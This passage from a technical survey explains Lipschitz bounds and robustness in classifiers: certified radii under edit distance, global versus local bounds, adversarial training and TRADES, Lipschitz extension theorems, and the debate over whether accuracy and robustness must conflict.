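The usual distances between lists of numbers do not apply directly to text, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) points out, because text consists of characters and inserting a letter changes its length. The paper describes the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, as a proper replacement. This is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

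Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, developed the first method for bounding the Lipschitz constant of a convolutional text classifier in this distance. Let g(S) be the lead of the correct class over a rival on text S. They calculate a number G such that

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G · (edit distance between S and S′).

The certified radius is the smallest value of g(S)/G across all rivals, rounded down because edits come in whole numbers. For example, a lead of 2.7 with G = 1 certifies two edits.

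G is the product of three constants, one for each layer. The first layer turns each character into a vector. An insertion or deletion adds or removes one vector, and a replacement swaps one for another, so this layer's constant is the larger of the longest vector's length and the greatest distance between two vectors. A convolutional layer then reads overlapping windows of 5 or 10 characters. One character appears in several windows, so this layer's constant is the sum of the sizes of the weight matrices for all positions in the window. The last layer's constant is the size of the difference between the two classes' weights. During training, Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at or below 1.

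On AG-News, a collection of news texts sorted by topic, the most accurate version had a clean accuracy of 74.8%. Its certified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. Trying every possible single edit, up to 85,686 variants per text, showed a true robust accuracy of 62.1%, so the bound failed to certify more than a third of the texts that were actually robust. Computing the bound took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit.

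They also tested a penalty λG instead of dividing by the constants, on a collection of film-review sentences. With λ = 0.01, clean accuracy was 81.6% but certified accuracy was 0.1%. With λ = 0.1, clean accuracy fell to 57.5%, close to the 55.7% of a classifier that always gives the same answer. Division gave 66.6% clean and 7.2% certified accuracy. They tried only three nonzero penalty weights, so a weight between 0.01 and 0.1 might have done better.

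The method does not yet cover transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers usually group characters into longer units before processing them, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that no Lipschitz constant is known for that step. The standard attention layers that follow have no finite Lipschitz constant. Edit distance is also a crude measure of how much meaning changes. Replacing one letter turns "I do not recommend it" into "I do now recommend it", which should change a sentiment classifier's output.

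### Four ranges for the constraint

After choosing a distance, the designer decides which pairs of inputs the inequality has to cover. The table compares what four common choices of pairs guarantee at an input outside the training set.

| Pairs the constraint covers | Guarantee at an unseen input |
|---|---|
| All pairs of inputs | The predicted class is stable within a radius given by the lead of the top score and L |
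| Pairs of training points | None |
| Each training point and every input within distance R of it | None, unless the unseen input lies within a training point's certified radius |
| Each training point and the worst input that a search finds within distance ε | None |

Restricting the constraint to training pairs makes it easy to check, because there are only n(n − 1)/2 inequalities. But it leaves the function free everywhere else. Take 21 training inputs, spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and the function

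f(x) = 2x − 1 + 3 sin(20πx).

The sine is zero at all 21 inputs, so the ratio of output change to input change is exactly 2 on every training pair. The function therefore satisfies the bound L = 2 on the training set, even though its slope reaches 2 + 60π ≈ 190. The score is −1 at x = 0 and 2.05 at x = 0.025, so a step of 0.025 changes the predicted class. With an added training point at 0.025, this function would violate the bound, but a higher-frequency sine that is also zero at the new point would satisfy it.

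A bound that covers a neighbourhood of each training point rules out such oscillations close to the data. If the inequality holds between x_i and every input within distance R of it, the predicted class cannot change within r_i of x_i, where r_i is the smaller of R and the usual certified radius at x_i. An unseen input at distance s < r_i from x_i therefore gets the same predicted class as x_i, and its prediction is stable within r_i − s. This seldom helps for images, because the distance from a new image to the nearest training image is usually much larger than the size of the perturbations of interest.

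### Global and local bounds

A designer can also calculate a local bound around each new input when it arrives. This bound limits the slope only within some distance R of that input, while a global bound covers all pairs of inputs.

Hein and Andriushchenko argued for local bounds because a good classifier may be nearly flat over large regions and steep only where the class changes. Suppose the score is 10x, clipped to between −1 and 1, which makes it flat except between −0.1 and 0.1. At x = 1 the score is 1, and the class boundary is a distance of 1 away. The global Lipschitz constant is 10, which certifies a radius of only 0.1. The function is flat within 0.9 of x = 1, so a local calculation certifies a radius of 0.9.

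Their theorem does this calculation for several classes. For each R, it divides the predicted class's lead over each other class by the steepest slope of that lead within distance R of the input, and takes the smallest result. The radius cannot exceed R, because the slope bound covers only points within that distance. The final certificate uses the R that gives the largest radius. On networks with one hidden layer, radii from the global bound averaged between 13% and 69% of the local ones, depending on the data set and the training method. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) also reports that, for an MNIST classifier, the global constant gave a radius 53% smaller than the local one did.

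Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global bounds would be too coarse for deep networks. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, replied that the steepness is avoidable. In the clipped example, the function f(x) = x predicts the same classes with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its global bound certifies the full radius of 1 at x = 1. They prove that if a local bound certifies every point in a finite set at size ε, another function gives those points the same classes and certifies them with a global bound. They construct this function by dividing the input space into cells, one around each point, and setting the score to the distance from the nearest border between differently labelled cells. This works because certified points of different classes must be more than 2ε apart.

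The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, but Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find it and that the calculated global bound may be much larger than the true constant. Still, their networks, using only global bounds, reached 63% certified accuracy on MNIST for perturbations of Euclidean size up to 1.58, better than earlier methods. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) then reported further gains from including a local bound in training. So local bounds can help with the networks that training produces, even if the best possible function would not need them.

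Local bounds also take more computation, because each input needs its own calculation, whereas a global bound is calculated once after training. Calculating the exact local constant is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all networks, and practical methods calculate an upper limit instead. Hein and Andriushchenko also trained networks with a penalty on the squared gradients of the score differences. That penalty acts only at the training points, so the guarantee still requires a separate calculation at each input.

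### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training searches for the most harmful perturbation around each training point and trains on the result. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) made this min–max problem its central object:

minimise over f:  Σ max ℓ(f(x_i + δ), y_i), with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Projected gradient descent, the usual method of searching for the maximum, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and brings it back whenever it leaves the allowed region. Ten steps add ten gradient calculations to each weight update.

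If the search were exact, a worst-case cross-entropy below log 2 ≈ 0.69 at a training point would guarantee that the correct class has a probability above one half throughout the region around that point. But the search may miss the worst perturbation. As Brau and colleagues point out, adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss and provides no guarantee of robustness. Even an exact search would provide no guarantee for unseen inputs.

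Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two goals again. They split the robust error, the share of inputs that some perturbation of size ε can push to a wrong answer, into two parts. The natural error counts inputs that are already wrong, and the boundary error counts inputs that are right but lie within ε of a class boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part. In its common multi-class form, with p(x) for the softmax probabilities at x, it is:

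minimise over f:  Σ [ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + λ · max KL(p(x_i) ‖ p(x_i + δ)) ], with the maximum over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a perturbation moves the probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. With a weight of λ = 6, which *SORA* (2026) uses for CIFAR-10, the divergence adds 1.36 to the objective. Zhang and colleagues define λ as the reciprocal of this weight.

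Like a Lipschitz penalty, the TRADES penalty depends on how the output changes and does not use the label. But it measures the largest output change within distance ε of the input, while a Lipschitz penalty measures the ratio of output change to input change. A function with steep ripples of small height can therefore have a small TRADES penalty.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of the penalty weight with an example in which inputs are spread evenly along a line and the correct class alternates every ε. A classifier that follows the labels makes no errors on clean inputs, but a perturbation can change its answer on any of them. A constant classifier is right half the time, with or without perturbations. TRADES approaches the classifier that follows the labels as the penalty weight goes to zero, and the constant classifier as the weight grows.

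Both objectives remain in wide use. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) chose them as the two losses for its comparison because they are popular, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes extensions of adversarial training to vision-language models and to language models that must withstand jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. Robust models are still less accurate on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that the ten most robust models on each of its benchmarks were 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on these inputs than the median ordinary model. *Auto-ART* also cites evidence that, under some settings, TRADES merely hides the gradients that attacks rely on, which makes a model look more robust than it is.

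### How a Lipschitz bound limits the worst-case loss

A Lipschitz bound limits the min–max objective without any search. A perturbation of size at most ε moves the scores by at most L·ε, so it raises the loss at a training point by at most Lip(ℓ)·L·ε. Summed over the n training points, this is the earlier bound for shifted data with ρ = ε:

worst-case training loss ≤ training loss + n · Lip(ℓ) · L · ε.

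Cisse and colleagues prove the same inequality for the average loss over the data distribution, without the factor n. For cross-entropy, they give Lip(ℓ) ≤ √2 for Euclidean distance and Lip(ℓ) ≤ 2 for largest-coordinate distance. Because L applies to all pairs of inputs, a perturbation can raise the loss at an unseen input by at most Lip(ℓ)·L·ε.

The inequality becomes an equality for a weighted sum with absolute error, because an attacker can always move the score Lε further from its target.

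With cross-entropy, the bound is usually loose. In the earlier example, the scores were 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, cat was correct, and the loss was 0.20. With L = 2 and ε = 0.5, the bound allows the loss to reach 0.20 + 1.41 = 1.61. But the score vector can move by at most 1.0, and the highest loss within that distance is 0.56. The bound uses the loss's maximum slope of √2, but cross-entropy gets that steep only when the model gives nearly all the probability to a wrong class, and in this example its slope starts at 0.22.

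The function f can loosen the bound further. L is set by f's steepest point, which may be far from the data, and the scores may be unable to move in the direction that raises the loss fastest. In practice, the designer also has to replace Lip(f) with a computable bound, which may be many times larger. If L uses Euclidean distance but ε limits the largest change in any coordinate, converting between them adds another factor of up to √d. A large value on the right-hand side is therefore weak evidence that a model is fragile, but a small value proves that its worst-case loss is low.

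### Penalising violations at sampled neighbours

Another way to control the function near the data, which takes less computation, is to add random noise to each training point and penalise the network if its output changes too much. Usama and Chang (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity*, penalised the amount by which the ratio of output change to input change exceeded L. On CIFAR-10, training with noise of standard deviation 0.25 lowered one network's clean accuracy from 92.8% to between 82.5% and 89.0%, depending on the settings, and raised its accuracy on test images with random noise of 0.3 from 38.3% to between 45.8% and 63.0%. Training noise of 0.05 left clean accuracy almost unchanged, but most of the improvement on noisy images disappeared.

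*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses a similar penalty for classifiers that compare images with stored example images, called prototypes. A network φ turns each image and each prototype into a short list of numbers, its embedding. The classifier then picks the class of the prototype whose embedding is closest to the image's.

Let d₁ be the distance from an image's embedding to the nearest prototype of the correct class, d₂ the distance to the nearest prototype of a wrong class, and r = (d₂ − d₁)/2. Moving the embedding by less than r cannot change the predicted class. If the embedding function φ has Lipschitz constant L around the image, then changing the image by less than r/L cannot change the predicted class either. For example, if d₁ = 0.04, d₂ = 0.10 and L = 0.032, then r = 0.03 and the radius r/L is about 0.94.

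To push φ towards such a bound, Khan and colleagues draw a neighbour x_i′ of each training point by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. They then minimise

cross-entropy + λ · Σ max(0, ‖φ(x_i) − φ(x_i′)‖² − L²‖x_i − x_i′‖²).

A pair that satisfies the bound adds nothing to the penalty. The method needs one extra pass through the network per batch, which takes far less computation than searching for the worst perturbation.

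The three settings interact:

- L sets the threshold for a violation. At 0.707 and above, the penalty had almost no effect, because ordinary training already kept φ below that. Lowering L from 0.032 to 0 changed little. A smaller L also shrinks the distances between embeddings, and r with them, so the radius r/L does not simply grow as L falls.
- λ sets how heavily violations count against the classification loss.
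- σ sets how far away the neighbours are. On MNIST, σ = 0.1 puts them at a Euclidean distance of about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. A larger σ made the penalty easier to satisfy, because the allowed change keeps growing with distance while the actual change in the embedding levels off.

Khan and colleagues fixed L at 0.032 and varied λ on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows clean accuracy and, in brackets, the share of sampled pairs that violated the bound.

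| Data set | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% (87%) | 98.3% (25%) | 98.1% (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1% (100%) | 75.5% (95%) | 67.0% (40%) |
| Imagenette | 76.4% (98%) | 66.5% (55%) | 30.7% (13%) |

Raising λ from 1 to 100 lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on MNIST, 11 on CIFAR-10 and 46 on Imagenette. Part of the Imagenette drop may come from the training schedule. Imagenette has only 9,469 training images, and the constrained network learned more slowly but got the same 50 passes through the data as the others. Khan and colleagues chose λ = 10 for their main experiments. With that setting, the prototype classifier was about 53% accurate on MNIST under an attack of 0.20 per pixel, while every unconstrained model fell to nearly zero.

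They do not claim a certificate, because the penalty only discourages violations at the sampled neighbours. Some violations remained at every λ. On CIFAR-10 with λ = 10, the average ratio of embedding change to input change was 0.081, about 2.5 times the target, and the true Lipschitz constant is at least as large as this average.

The ratio measured on random neighbours can also be far smaller than the ratio in the worst direction. If φ were a linear map from 784 pixels to the 16 numbers of the MNIST embedding, the average ratio over random directions would be at most √(16/784) = 1/7 of its Lipschitz constant. The average measured on MNIST was 0.028, below the target of 0.032. For a linear map, that average would imply a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.2, and the radius of 0.94 in the example above would shrink to 0.15 or less.

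## Checking whether the data allow both goals, and solving the problem exactly

Before training a model, a designer can check from the data alone whether a Lipschitz bound leaves room for a perfect fit. If f(x_i) = y_i at every training point, the constraint on a pair of training inputs becomes |y_i − y_j| ≤ L‖x_i − x_j‖. So L must be at least

L₀ = max |y_i − y_j| / ‖x_i − x_j‖, over all pairs of training points.

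If the Lipschitz bound is below L₀, no function that satisfies it can fit every label, however large the model. An extension theorem from 1934 guarantees that such a function exists when the bound is L₀ or higher. The same theorem reduces the search over all functions to a convex problem with one unknown per training point, which standard software can solve for small data sets.

### Reading the largest ratio

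For two classes labelled −1 and +1, L₀ is the constant 2/c from an earlier section, where c is the shortest distance between two training inputs of different classes. In *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004) derive this value for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. With more than two classes, if each label vector has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, different labels are √2 apart, so L₀ = √2/c.

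A perfect fit to the label vectors has a margin of 1, so the certified radius is 1/(√2 · √2/c) = c/2, the same as for two classes. Rescaling the labels changes L₀ but not c, which makes c more useful for classification. Giving every training point a certified radius of ε requires c ≥ 2ε. If one pair of points with different labels is much closer together than the rest, that pair sets the limit for the whole function. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that a classifier with zero training error will have a large Lipschitz constant near such a pair.

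In regression, measurement noise can inflate L₀. If the true function has slope 1 and the labels have errors of about 0.1, two inputs 0.001 apart can have labels that differ by 0.1, a ratio of 100. If the same input appears twice with different labels, no finite L allows a perfect fit. L₀ is therefore a poor target for L. Listing the pairs with the highest ratios is more useful, because they can be checked for duplicates, wrong labels and faulty measurements.

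The check needs n(n − 1)/2 distances. For MNIST, this means about 1.4 trillion multiplications, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes.

### Extending n values to every input

Suppose the designer has picked an output z_i for each training input. These outputs may differ from the labels, but every pair satisfies |z_i − z_j| ≤ L‖x_i − x_j‖. E. J. McShane and Hassler Whitney showed in 1934 that some function takes all these values and satisfies the bound L everywhere. Two such functions have simple formulas:

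f_high(x) = min over i of (z_i + L‖x − x_i‖)

f_low(x) = max over i of (z_i − L‖x − x_i‖)

For f_high, the triangle inequality implies that moving from x to x′ changes each term z_i + L‖x − x_i‖ by at most L‖x − x′‖, so the minimum of the terms also changes by at most that much. At a training input x_j, term j equals z_j. Every other term is z_i + L‖x_j − x_i‖, which is at least z_j by the pairwise condition, so f_high(x_j) = z_j. The argument for f_low is the same with the signs reversed.

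Any other function f that has these values and satisfies the bound lies between f_low and f_high, because f(x) can differ from each z_i by at most L‖x − x_i‖. The smaller the gap between f_low(x) and f_high(x), the more tightly the training values determine the output at x. Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026), in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, note that this gap is at most 2L times the distance from x to the nearest training input.

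For a classifier with K scores, extending each score separately with constant L only guarantees a constant of √K·L for the whole vector, about 3.2L for ten classes. Mojżesz Kirszbraun proved a stronger theorem, also in 1934, which guarantees an extension with constant L when both inputs and outputs use Euclidean distance. At a new input x, the output must lie in a ball of radius L‖x − x_i‖ around every z_i, and the theorem guarantees that all these balls share a point.

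With other distances, the balls may have no common point. For example, the inputs (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1) are all 2 apart when input changes are measured by the largest coordinate. If they map to the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of Euclidean length 2, then L = 1 on all three pairs. The origin is at distance 1 from each input, so its output would have to lie within 1 of every corner. No such point exists, because the centre of the triangle is 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 from each corner and every other point is farther from at least one of them. This problem does not arise if the outputs also use largest-coordinate distance, because each score can then have its own McShane–Whitney extension.

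Kirszbraun's theorem has no formula as simple as the two above, but *Regression via Kirszbraun Extension* (Biess, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2019) gives a fast way to compute an approximate output. The algorithm repeatedly averages the known outputs, gives more weight to the training points whose balls the average misses, and returns the mean of the averages from all rounds. Its running time grows roughly in proportion to n and to the number of input and output coordinates. The paper tests it on a simulated robotics task, translating the pose of an arm with five links into the matching pose of an arm with three. With 10,000 training poses, the mean squared distance from the correct pose was 0.0009, compared with 0.137 for a standard method that takes weighted averages of nearby examples. With 100 poses, the figures were 0.025 and 0.163.

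### A convex problem in n unknowns

The original objective has a function as its unknown and infinitely many constraints. The extension theorems allow the designer to solve this finite problem instead:

minimise over z_1, …, z_n:  Σ ℓ(z_i, y_i)

subject to:  ‖z_i − z_j‖ ≤ L‖x_i − x_j‖ for all pairs of training points.

The two problems have the same lowest loss. Any function that satisfies the bound everywhere gives n values that satisfy the pairwise constraints, with the same training loss. Conversely, any n values that satisfy the constraints extend to a function that satisfies the bound everywhere, with the same loss. An earlier section showed that a function constrained only on training pairs can still oscillate between training points. The extension cannot do this because it satisfies the bound everywhere.

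Von Luxburg and Bousquet used this reduction for two-class problems in the penalty form. Their loss is max(0, 1 − y_i z_i), which is zero when the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1. This loss and absolute error both give a linear program, while squared error gives a quadratic one.

If the loss is strictly convex, as squared error is, the values z_i are unique. If L is below L₀, the outputs for at least one pair also differ by as much as the bound allows. Otherwise the designer could lower the loss by moving every z_i a little towards its label without breaking a constraint. Sanjuan and colleagues prove a version of this for grouped data and use their method to forecast the share of mated sows that give birth on commercial pig farms. Their forecast combines a global fit, which constrains all pairs of records, with a local fit, which constrains only pairs from the same farm.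 The local fit uses the same bound for every farm. If a farm's largest label ratio is within that bound, its outputs in the local fit equal its labels. For any other farm, the outputs have a Lipschitz constant exactly equal to the bound.

Large problems are slow to solve because they have so many pairs. According to Biess and colleagues, a general-purpose solver for n unknowns and m constraints takes time of order √m·(m + n)·n². With all pairs included, this grows like n⁵, so doubling the data multiplies the time by 32. The running time of their approximate algorithm grows roughly like m^1.5, or n³ with all pairs. When the inputs vary in only a few directions, a much smaller set of pairs, about proportional to n, is enough to keep the remaining pairs close to the bound. Doubling the data then multiplies the approximate algorithm's time by about 2.8.

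Other methods start with a smaller problem. *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* (2011) solves a linear program on a well-spaced subset of the training inputs and extends the result to the rest. Sanjuan and colleagues use constraint generation, which solves the problem with constraints on only a few pairs of inputs, adds pairs whose constraints the solution violates, and solves it again.

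### Three points under a bound of 0.5

Let the inputs be 0, 1 and 2, with labels 0, 1 and 0. Neighbouring labels differ by 1 over a distance of 1, so L₀ = 1, and a bound of L = 0.5 rules out a perfect fit. With squared error, the solution is unique. Because the data are symmetric, the outputs must be too, so they have the form a, b, a. The bound requires b − a ≤ 0.5, and the solution uses all of it. The loss is then

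2a² + (1 − b)² = 2a² + (0.5 − a)².

Its derivative, 6a − 1, is zero at a = 1/6. The outputs are then 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and the training loss is 1/36 + 1/9 + 1/36 = 1/6. The same calculation for a general L gives J(L) = (2/3)(1 − L)² for L up to 1, and zero for larger L.

The McShane–Whitney formulas then give the outputs elsewhere. At x = 0.5:

f_high = min(1/6 + 0.25, 2/3 + 0.25, 1/6 + 0.75) = 5/12

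f_low = max(1/6 − 0.25, 2/3 − 0.25, 1/6 − 0.75) = 5/12

The output has to be 5/12, because the function must rise at the maximum slope from 1/6 to 2/3. At x = 3, the formulas give f_high = 1/6 + 0.5 = 2/3 and f_low = 1/6 − 0.5 = −1/3. Any output in that range is optimal, because x = 3 does not enter the training loss. Outputs between training points can also not be uniquely determined. For example, with L = 2 the fit is perfect, but the output at 0.5 can be anything from 0 to 1.

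The designer therefore needs a rule for choosing among optimal functions. Von Luxburg and Bousquet take the average of f_high and f_low, which is 1/6 at x = 3. *Non-parametric Binary regression in metric spaces with KL loss* (2020) instead picks the output whose steepest slope to any training point is smallest. At x = 3 this output is 1/3, which has a slope of 1/6 to each of the points at 1 and 2.

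An exact solution can still predict badly on new inputs. Von Luxburg and Bousquet prove that in a two-class problem with L = L₀ and a perfect fit, the average of f_high and f_low predicts the same class as the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input. They warn that optimising over all Lipschitz functions might overfit and suggest searching a smaller family of functions. Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, are the special case in which that family contains only linear functions.

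The loss also affects which labels the solution fits. With absolute error and L = 0.5, the three outputs are 0, 0.5 and 0, so the two outer labels fit exactly and all the error falls on the middle one, as if it were an outlier. Sanjuan and colleagues found a related difference in the penalty form. With absolute error summed over the training points, a perfect fit remains optimal if λ is at most the smallest distance between two inputs and no input appears with two different labels. With the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors, any positive λ moves the solution away from a perfect fit unless all the labels are equal. Absolute error is therefore a poor choice for a designer who wants a small λ to smooth the function slightly.

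### Where the bound changes the solution

Only two of the three constraints affect the solution in this example. In convex optimisation, each constraint has a multiplier, the rate at which the loss falls as the constraint loosens. The multiplier is 1/3 for each of the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 2). It is 0 for the pair (0, 2), whose outputs are equal although the bound would let them differ by 1. Raising L loosens both active constraints, so the training loss falls at a rate of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. This rate equals −J′(0.5), so it is also the penalty weight λ that gives the same solution.

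Krishnan and colleagues carry this idea over to the whole input space. Because a Lipschitz bound on a single score amounts to a limit on the length of its gradient, they can replace the constraints on pairs with one constraint at each input, whose multiplier is a function m(x). For a strictly convex loss, they prove that the best f and its multiplier are unique and satisfy

∇·(P m ∇f) = P g.

Here P(x) is the density of inputs at x, and g(x) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the score, averaged over the labels that occur at x. m(x) is zero wherever the gradient's norm is less than L.

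The same equation describes steady heat flow, with f as the temperature, P·m as the conductivity, and the labels as sources and sinks of heat. Where the slope reaches L, the conductivity can be positive, which brings outputs at neighbouring inputs closer together. Where the slope is below L, the conductivity is zero and the equation reduces to g(x) = 0, so f(x) is the output with the lowest expected loss at x, without any smoothing. By contrast, a penalty on the squared gradient flattens every slope, including those that already satisfy the bound.

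Krishnan and colleagues place vertices in the input space, assign each labelled example to the nearest one, and join nearby vertices with edges. Each vertex has one score vector, so the task is again the finite convex problem, except that several examples share an output. Their algorithm alternates between updating the scores and updating a multiplier for each edge. It first moves the scores a small step to lower the loss and the violations of the bound, weighted by the multipliers. It then raises the multipliers of edges that violate the bound and lowers the others, but never below zero. Because the problem is convex, this process converges to the solution.

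In their experiments, they joined each vertex to only its 5 or 10 nearest neighbours. Vertices farther apart constrain each other only through chains of edges, which are usually longer than the straight line between them, so the ratio of output change to input distance can exceed L for such a pair. They also gave each test input the scores of its nearest vertex, which makes the scores jump at the midpoint between neighbouring vertices. Guaranteeing the bound everywhere would require constraining all pairs of vertices and using a Kirszbraun extension.

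On MNIST, with 5,000 vertices, test accuracy, confidence and the sensitivity of the scores to perturbations all rose with L. The bound affected the solution only below about L = 175, because above that the unconstrained solution already satisfied it. This threshold depends on the scale of the inputs and does not carry over to other experiments. Two probability vectors are at most √2 apart, so the output can change 175 times as much as the input only between vertices within 0.008 of each other. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that distance would amount to two grey levels in a single pixel, so the experiment probably used another scale.

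### Minimising the Lipschitz constant under a loss budget

In the second step described earlier, Krishnan and colleagues minimise Lip(f) within a fixed loss allowance. Lip(f) is hard to minimise directly because it depends only on where f is steepest. They replace it with a power mean, which raises all slopes to the power k, averages them, and takes the k-th root. If f has slope 1 on half of its region and slope 2 on the other half, the power mean is 1.58 for k = 2, 1.87 for k = 10 and 1.97 for k = 50. They prove that as k grows, the smallest power mean achievable within the allowance converges to the smallest achievable Lipschitz constant. Their algorithm increases k step by step and starts each step from the previous solution.

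They tested this on a checkerboard, where the input is a point in a square and the label is the colour of its cell. As the allowance grew, the smallest Lipschitz constant fell. Test accuracy stayed at 0.93 until the allowance reached 0.25, then dropped to 0.54, close to chance. Confidence fell smoothly over the same range and reached 0.5 when accuracy dropped. The scores for the two colours moved closer together, but the higher one stayed higher until they met.

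Krishnan and colleagues conclude that every level of loss has a smallest possible Lipschitz constant, which depends on the loss function and the data distribution but not on the model. This trade-off between loss and the steadiness of the scores does not necessarily imply one between accuracy and the stability of the predicted class. In the earlier two-point example, the certified radius stayed at 1/2 as L fell because the scores shrank in proportion to L.

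### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Researchers disagree about whether the data make the drop in clean accuracy of robust models unavoidable or better training could prevent it.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a distribution for which the drop is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability 95%, for example, and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean μy and variance 1, where μ is small.

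With 10,000 weak features and μ = 0.03, one weak feature alone predicts the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all of them has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by up to ε can shift this average by ε, which lowers its accuracy to 97.7% at ε = 0.01, 50% at ε = 0.03 and 0.1% at ε = 0.06. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so these attacks cannot change its sign, and a classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without them.

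The certified radii differ in the same way. Both the strong feature and the average have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in largest-coordinate distance, but the strong feature's score has size 1 and the average's has size about 0.03. Their certified radii are therefore 1 and about 0.03.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can avoid the conflict once ε ≥ 2μ. The strong feature contradicts the label on 5% of inputs, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be wrong on at most 0.01/0.05 = 20% of those. An attacker can take an ordinary input of class +1 and lower every weak feature by 2μ. The strong feature still equals +1, but the weak features now have the distribution of class −1, so the input looks exactly like one of class −1 with a contradictory strong feature. The classifier answers −1 on at least 80% of such inputs. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 20% =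 19%, and the limit is lower if some of its clean errors fall on ordinary inputs. At 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%. More data cannot help, because the proof covers every classifier, including the best possible one for a fully known distribution.

To check whether real images have this problem, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the shortest distance between images of different classes in four data sets. Distances and perturbation sizes are measured as the largest difference in any single coordinate, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

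| Data set | Two training images | A test image and a training image | Twice the typical ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.010 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε, though for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet this is true only after removing a few training images, which were duplicates with conflicting labels or very noisy pictures. In SVHN, three of the 73,257 images were removed.

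Yang and colleagues then prove that when classes are at least c apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. Their classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible input of each class and picks the class with the shortest distance. An input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least c from every other. After a perturbation smaller than c/2, its own class is less than c/2 away and every other class is more than c/2 away, so the prediction doesn't change. When there are two classes and distances are measured only to training points, this is the nearest-neighbour solution that von Luxburg and Bousquet described 16 years earlier.

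The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about overlap between the classes. Tsipras and colleagues use normal distributions, which extend over all real numbers, so either class can produce the same weak features, and c is zero for the distribution as a whole. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the correct class alternates along a line and the classes touch, so c is zero there too. Yang and colleagues' proof requires c to be at least 2ε for every input that can occur, including inputs nobody has collected.

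A finite sample can't confirm that condition. Suppose we draw 60,000 examples from the distribution above, with its 10,000 weak features, and apply the separation test. The probability that two examples of different classes differ by 4 or less in every feature is about 3 in 10²¹. The shortest distance among the 900 million pairs from different classes is therefore almost certainly above 4, more than 30 times the 0.12 that the test requires for ε = 0.06. The sample passes, but no classifier with 99% clean accuracy exceeds 19% under attack on new data. A short distance would reveal a real obstacle for those training points, but a long one shows only that some function fits the sample robustly, not that a robust function will be accurate on new inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness for the underlying distribution, but they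 expect both to be high on these test sets because close images of different classes are rare.

The conflict also depends on noise in the strong feature. If that feature always matched the label, a classifier that used only it would be perfectly accurate and would withstand any ε below 1, even though the weak features still overlap. The conflict arises because the robust information is incomplete and the rest is easy to manipulate when the perturbation is large enough. At ε = 0.01, the average of the weak features is still more accurate under attack than the strong feature. A designer who picks ε larger than the application needs can therefore create a conflict that the data alone would not cause.

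Some evidence suggests that real classifiers use weak features in this way. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST and found that the ordinary one gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while the robust one ignored pixels whose predictiveness fell below a threshold. Adding less predictive pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. They also argue that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may get part of their accuracy from weak features and would lose that part under robust training. Yang and colleagues attribute this loss to training methods instead. In their experiments, the most robust methods, including adversarial training and TRADES, did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and improved accuracy on both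 clean and attacked images.

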